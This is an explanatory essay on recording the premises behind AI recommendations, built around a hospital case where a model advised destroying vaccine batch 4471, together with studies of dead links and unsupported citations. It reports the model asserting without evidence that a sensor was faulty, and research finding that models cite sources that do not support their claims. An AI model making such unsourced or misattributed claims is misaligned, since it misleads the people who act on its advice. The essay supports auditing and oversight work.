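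The premise field takes the most care. Each entry should state only one premise, and a sentence contains more than one if part of it could be true while the rest is false. "Batch 4471 was in the warm refrigerator" contains two premises, that the batch was in the refrigerator and that the refrigerator was warm, because the first could be true while the second is false.

Staff should save the source document and mark the relevant passage in it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, stresses that checking a claim must take much less effort than generating it. A 40-page leaflet with no page reference doesn't meet that condition, even if it contains the right figure.

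Software should log which files the approver opened, because people's accounts of what they checked can be unreliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

The outcome should go in a new entry that leaves the earlier fields unchanged. Otherwise, someone who knows that the vaccine was good may rewrite the old entries to look more doubtful than they were. Reviewers can later use hashes to check whether anyone changed them.

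### The completed record for batch 4471

Suppose a delivery driver put new stock into refrigerator 3 at 07:20 on 3 March. Sensor A, near the door, read 11 °C from 07:30 to 13:30, while sensor B, on the back shelf, read 6 °C. At 13:50 a pharmacy assistant phoned the driver, who said he had shut the door. Nobody recorded the call, but the assistant typed a note about it into the alert.

Whether the door was open affects how to interpret the two readings. If it was ajar, both sensors could have been right, with warm air near the door and cold air at the back. If it was shut, one of them was probably wrong, and according to the software's answer it was sensor B. The advice therefore depended on five premises.

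| Premise | Source kept | Dates | Status on 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refrigerator 3 stood at 11 °C from 07:30 to 13:30 on 3 March | Sensor A's file | Observed during those hours; sensor last tested 14 months earlier | Disputed, because sensor B read 6 °C |
| 2. The manufacturer's limit for this vaccine is 8 °C | Leaflet, edition 4, page 2 | Pharmacy confirmed on 1 March that this edition was current | Supported |
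| 3. Batch 4471 was in refrigerator 3 during those hours | Stock entry | Scanned in on 2 March at 17:40; not confirmed since | Supported, with no scan during the six hours |
| 4. The driver shut the door after the delivery | The assistant's note | Concerns 07:20; the driver spoke at 13:50 | Unverifiable, with no recording and no door sensor |
| 5. Sensor B was faulty | None | None | Stated by the model without a source |

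The other fields apply to the recommendation as a whole:

- Model input: both sensor files, the leaflet, the stock entry and the assistant's note
- Raw output: "Destroy batch 4471. Refrigerator 3 at 11 °C for six hours, limit 8 °C. Door reported shut, so sensor B probably faulty."
- Version: model 3.1, prompt 12, temperature setting 0
- Contrary evidence: sensor B's file. Staff searched the files of both sensors but not the maintenance records.
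- Approver's view: "Refrigerator 3 at 11 °C for six hours, limit 8 °C. Destroy batch 4471." Sensor B appeared only on a details page, which the pharmacist did not open.
- Action: the pharmacist approved at 14:03, a porter scanned the batch out of refrigerator 3 at 14:20, and the hospital burned all 200 vials on 4 March
- Outcome, added on 12 March: a technician tested both sensors and found that A read five degrees too high and B was accurate

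In September the supplier disputes the hospital's bill for the vaccine, and an investigator opens the record. The link to the leaflet now leads to the manufacturer's home page, so she uses the saved copy. She also searches the maintenance records, because the record lists them as unsearched, and finds a nurse's note from February saying that sensor A "seems to read high".

| Premise | Did the hospital's information support it? | Was it true? |
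|---|---|---|
| 1. Refrigerator at 11 °C | Sensor A's file did, but sensor B's file and the nurse's note counted against it | No. After correction, sensor A's readings also give 6 °C |
| 2. Limit of 8 °C | Yes | Yes. The manufacturer confirms that edition 4 was in force |
| 3. Batch in refrigerator 3 | Yes | Probably. It was there at both scans, and no system shows a move in between |
| 4. Door shut | Only by the driver's word, as the assistant noted it | Undecidable. A door sensor's log would have settled it |
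| 5. Sensor B faulty | No. Nothing in the input pointed to B rather than A | No |

The hospital destroyed vaccine that the refrigerator had not harmed that morning. The verdict on premise 1 has one weakness, because the technician tested sensor A nine days after the alert and the sensor could have become faulty in between. The nurse's note and sensor B's readings make that unlikely.

For this decision, the investigator doesn't need to settle premise 4, whether the driver had shut the door, because the technician showed that both sensors, correctly read, gave 6 °C. She can focus on three faults that the hospital can fix: a bad sensor, a screen that hid the contrary reading, and software that dismissed a sensor without evidence. She can use the prompt version to find other advice that may have the third fault.

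### Why a link is not enough

The dead link in the example is invented, but such failures are common. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, sampled almost a million web pages that existed between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 38% of the pages from 2013 and about a fifth of those from 2021 had vanished. These figures leave out pages that still open but have changed.

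Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured both problems for sources that AI systems had cited. The sample came from ExpertQA, a 2023 collection of AI answers that experts had checked, and covered claims whose sources the experts had judged to give at least partial support. In October 2026 Zhang's software tried to reopen the sources' 4,795 web addresses. It found that 11.8% were dead by error code alone, and 16.0% when the count included addresses that opened normally but led to an error message, a different page or a placeholder.

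Those addresses appeared in 6,156 claim-source pairs, and the software could check only 40.5% of the pairs against a live page. For many of the rest, the website refused access or the connection failed, and a person using an ordinary browser might have succeeded. Zhang also worked from a single location. But a reviewer with thousands of claims to check would also need software, and would meet many of the same refusals.

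Of the pages that Zhang could read and that had supported their claim in 2023, 5.8% no longer did. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites an older and much higher figure, that over 75% of web references in scholarly work led to altered content. The two figures come from different samples and also measure different things, since a page can change its layout or add a paragraph and still support the claim. Pages that no longer support their claim are more dangerous for a reviewer than pages that have only changed in these ways, because the reviewer may conclude that the model invented something the page once contained.

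Saving a copy of a page also requires checking that the copy contains the main content. When websites reported success to Zhang's simplest program, 20.9% of the pages it received lacked their main content. Some were empty frames that a browser would have filled in, and others were tests to check that the visitor was human. An automatic archive could store such a page as the source. Simple rules, such as flagging very short pages and redirects to the home page, caught 79% of the unusable pages in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. The best time to run these checks is the day of the decision, while somebody can still save the page properly.

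### How often citations fail to support the sentence

Even if a link works and the page has not changed, the page may not support the sentence that cites it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) and *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of language models that search the web.

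| Study | What the researchers tested | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in answers to popular searches, March and April 2026 | 11.0%, made up of claims that conflicted with the cited pages (4.1%) and claims those pages did not address (7.0%) |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in answers to 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | About 43%, after correction for the checking software's errors |
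| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 citations by ten models answering 11,200 questions from online forums | 30.6%, and from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited facts in research reports by leading commercial models, on questions drawn from a set of 130 | From 23% to 61% depending on the model |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different questions and different rules for what counted as support. Software made most of the judgments, and people checked samples. Onweller and colleagues may have overstated the failures, because they treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it and counted a fact as failed if the software was uncertain. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses. The tested models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Even at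 the lowest rate, 11%, about one claim in nine would be unsupported.

Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other tool calls two models could make for each report. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked, so anyone who tested only the links would have missed the decline.

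*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI investment research, reports an error that would have been obvious at once if the record had marked the relevant passage in the cited source. A model wrote that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited lists the closure under 3 November. In another example, the model gave the correct price of a company takeover but cited a page that apparently never existed.

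Such errors may occur partly because models find facts and attach citations separately. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss in which a model's decision to add a citation could be separated from whether the cited passage was the source of its statement. This fits the post-rationalised citations that Wallat and colleagues found.

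Agnoli and colleagues also graded the health answers against criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between an answer's accuracy and the share of its statements that the cited pages supported.

### Five kinds of unverifiable premise

A premise is unverifiable for a reviewer if that person can't confirm or refute it from the record and the sources open to them. A record that labels a premise unverifiable should therefore include who can't check it. "Unverifiable by the public; open to the inspector general" is more useful than "unverifiable" because readers then know whom to ask.

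The record should also separate premises that cannot be verified from those that nobody has verified. The driver's statement about the door was unverifiable, but the claim that sensor B was faulty was unverified, since a technician could have tested the sensor that afternoon. Calling the sensor claim unverifiable would have excused the hospital from an easy check.

Even when nobody can determine whether a premise is true, staff can record who vouches for it, how they tried to check it, and what would show it to be false.

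| Kind | Example | Who vouches for it | What staff tried | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected source | Fighters store rifles in the mill | The informant's handler, who knows the informant's access and past reliability | Asked a second informant | A search of the mill the same day that finds none |
| Evidence that perishes | The driver smelled of alcohol at 22:14 | The officer who stopped the driver | Offered a breath test, which the driver refused | A blood test soon afterwards that finds no alcohol |
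| Another person's intent | The buyer wants the pumps for an enrichment plant | The analyst who drew the conclusion | Compared the buyer's earlier orders | A contract to install these pumps at a waterworks |
| Absence | Nobody sleeps in the building | The team that watched it | Watched two of the four doors from 18:00 to 06:00 | Footage of a family leaving by a third door at dawn |
| Output of another model | The vehicle in the image is a tank | The person who accepted the classification from a named model and version | Asked for the original image, which the supplier had deleted | Another image, which shows a tractor |

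The record can identify a protected source by a code number instead of a name. A cleared reviewer then needs a way to look up the number and to check whether two reports that seem to agree came from the same informant.

Sometimes the recommended action destroys the evidence. The hospital burned all 200 vials, so no one could test whether the vaccine still worked. If it had kept five vials in another refrigerator, a laboratory could have tested them later, although the result would not have shown how warm refrigerator 3 had been.

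Intent is easier to discuss if the record separates what a person did from how someone interpreted it. A camera could have shown that "the man moved his hand to his waistband", but "the man was reaching for a weapon" adds a conclusion about his purpose. A reviewer may be able to confirm the movement and still disagree about the purpose.

When staff find nothing, they should record what they searched instead of stating that the thing does not exist. "Nobody entered by the north or east door between 18:00 and 06:00" is narrower than "nobody sleeps there", but somebody can check it against the footage. An empty result is stronger evidence when the search was more thorough. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that an archive of German university websites captured about 46% of the pages its software could have reached. Such an archive would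 be missing more than half of those pages, so failing to find a cited page there would be weak evidence that the citation was invented.

Another model's output can look like an independent source. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), a detector classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos that put the figure at about 16% of 19,154 cited pages. The gap may come from different questions or different detectors, and a detector can misjudge any single page. If an AI-written page names its sources, staff can trace the claim further back. If the earliest source they find is a model's output, they should record that, and they should not count three pages that repeat the claim as three sources.

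### Keeping the label attached

The safest place to mark a claim as uncheckable is inside the sentence that states it, because a label in a separate column is easy to lose when somebody copies the sentence into a summary. "The driver said by phone that he had shut the door; nobody could check this" is longer than "the door was shut", but a person or program that copies the whole sentence also copies the warning.

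Summaries have to be shorter, so an organisation needs rules for what they may omit. A summary may shorten the label, for instance to "door shut (driver's word, unchecked)", but if even that does not fit, it should omit the claim too. A conclusion that depends on a claim that cannot be checked should carry the same label. In the vaccine case, "sensor B was probably faulty" depended on the door being shut, so the screen should have shown "sensor B probably faulty, if the driver did shut the door".

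If every premise has a number, a program can check whether each labelled premise in a summary still has its label, and send the summary back if a label is missing. This check will be less reliable when a model has combined five premises into one sentence, so a person should compare the summary with the original when the consequences are serious.

### Is this too much to keep?

The objection that such records cost too much applies more to staff time than to storage. Software can save the snapshot, the input, the output, the version and the approver's screen automatically, but people still have to split the advice into premises, look for contrary evidence and follow up on the outcome. At one megabyte per recommendation, 2,000 recommendations a month would fill about 24 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Video and satellite images would need far more space.

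Suppose this work takes 20 minutes per recommendation, and 40 of the hospital's 2,000 monthly recommendations could seriously harm a patient or destroy scarce stock. Most of the others are for tasks such as reordering gloves.

| Approach | Full records a month | Staff time | Chance that a given serious decision has a full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capture | 2,000 | 667 hours | 100% |
| Capture scaled to the harm at stake | 40 | 13 hours | 100%, if staff recognised the decision as serious |
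| Random sample of 5% | 100 | 33 hours | 5% |

Recording everything is hard to justify for a recommendation about gloves. Scaling the record to the possible harm is the least burdensome option here, but it depends on judging that harm correctly in advance. When an analyst classified the Minab building as a Guard facility, years before anyone planned a strike, the entry may have looked like routine data entry. It is better to set the level of detail by the most serious action the entry could later support, which for a target database is an attack. The people whose work the record would expose should not be the only ones who choose that level.

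A random sample would most likely have left no full record for batch 4471, and nobody can now save a screen the approver saw last year. Sampling works better for auditing records that already exist.

A reasonable compromise is for software to fill in its fields for every recommendation, and for people to complete the other fields for all 40 serious decisions and a random 5% of the rest. In the hospital, that means 138 full records a month, which take 46 hours. The random sample would also show whether staff were misclassifying serious decisions as minor.

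Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to limit what a record holds. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent second record hold only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and retention. In their example, the mail gateway needs to record the recipient and the attachment's hash, but not the text of the email. For batch 4471, the investigator needs a way to contact the driver, but the supplier's copy can omit the driver's name.

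### When a thorough record flatters a weak premise

A nine-field record can make a poor claim look well founded, as the standard format did for the report on the Chinese ship. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, warns that citations can "simulate traceability". It separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the intended use. A complete record may answer the first two and lead a busy reader to think it has also answered the third.

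Seo and colleagues found that a model can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other. GPT-5 rarely cited an unsuitable type of source (8.0% of citations) but often distorted what its sources contained (42.3%). A Claude Haiku model cited unsuitable types more often (30.1%) but distorted its sources less often (12.3%). As with Steele's reports to the FBI, checking only whether each sentence matched its source would not have shown whether the source was good enough. A reviewer who did only that would have preferred the Claude model, although more of its sources were of a type too weak for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question.

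The objection is a good reason not to rate a premise by how many fields staff have filled in, because a completed field may describe weak evidence, such as "one telephone call, not recorded". The objection also affects what the approver should see first. For batch 4471, the screen could have shown "Second sensor reads 6 °C. No evidence that it is faulty" above the recommendation to destroy the batch. The pharmacist would have seen the recommendation's main weakness without opening the full record.

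Too much detail can discourage checking. A pharmacist who has to open nine fields for every alert may stop reading them. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar concern that asking people to approve every action one at a time may encourage them to trust the machine too readily. The approver needs a short list of the premises most likely to be wrong, and the full record is for investigators.

A hospital could test whether its new screen helps pharmacists catch bad recommendations by running a training exercise with known errors in some of the recommendations. One group of pharmacists would see the old one-line summary, and another would see the new screen. If the second group approved just as many bad recommendations and felt more confident about them, the screen would be making those recommendations seem more trustworthy than they are, and the hospital should redesign it before using it for real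 decisions.
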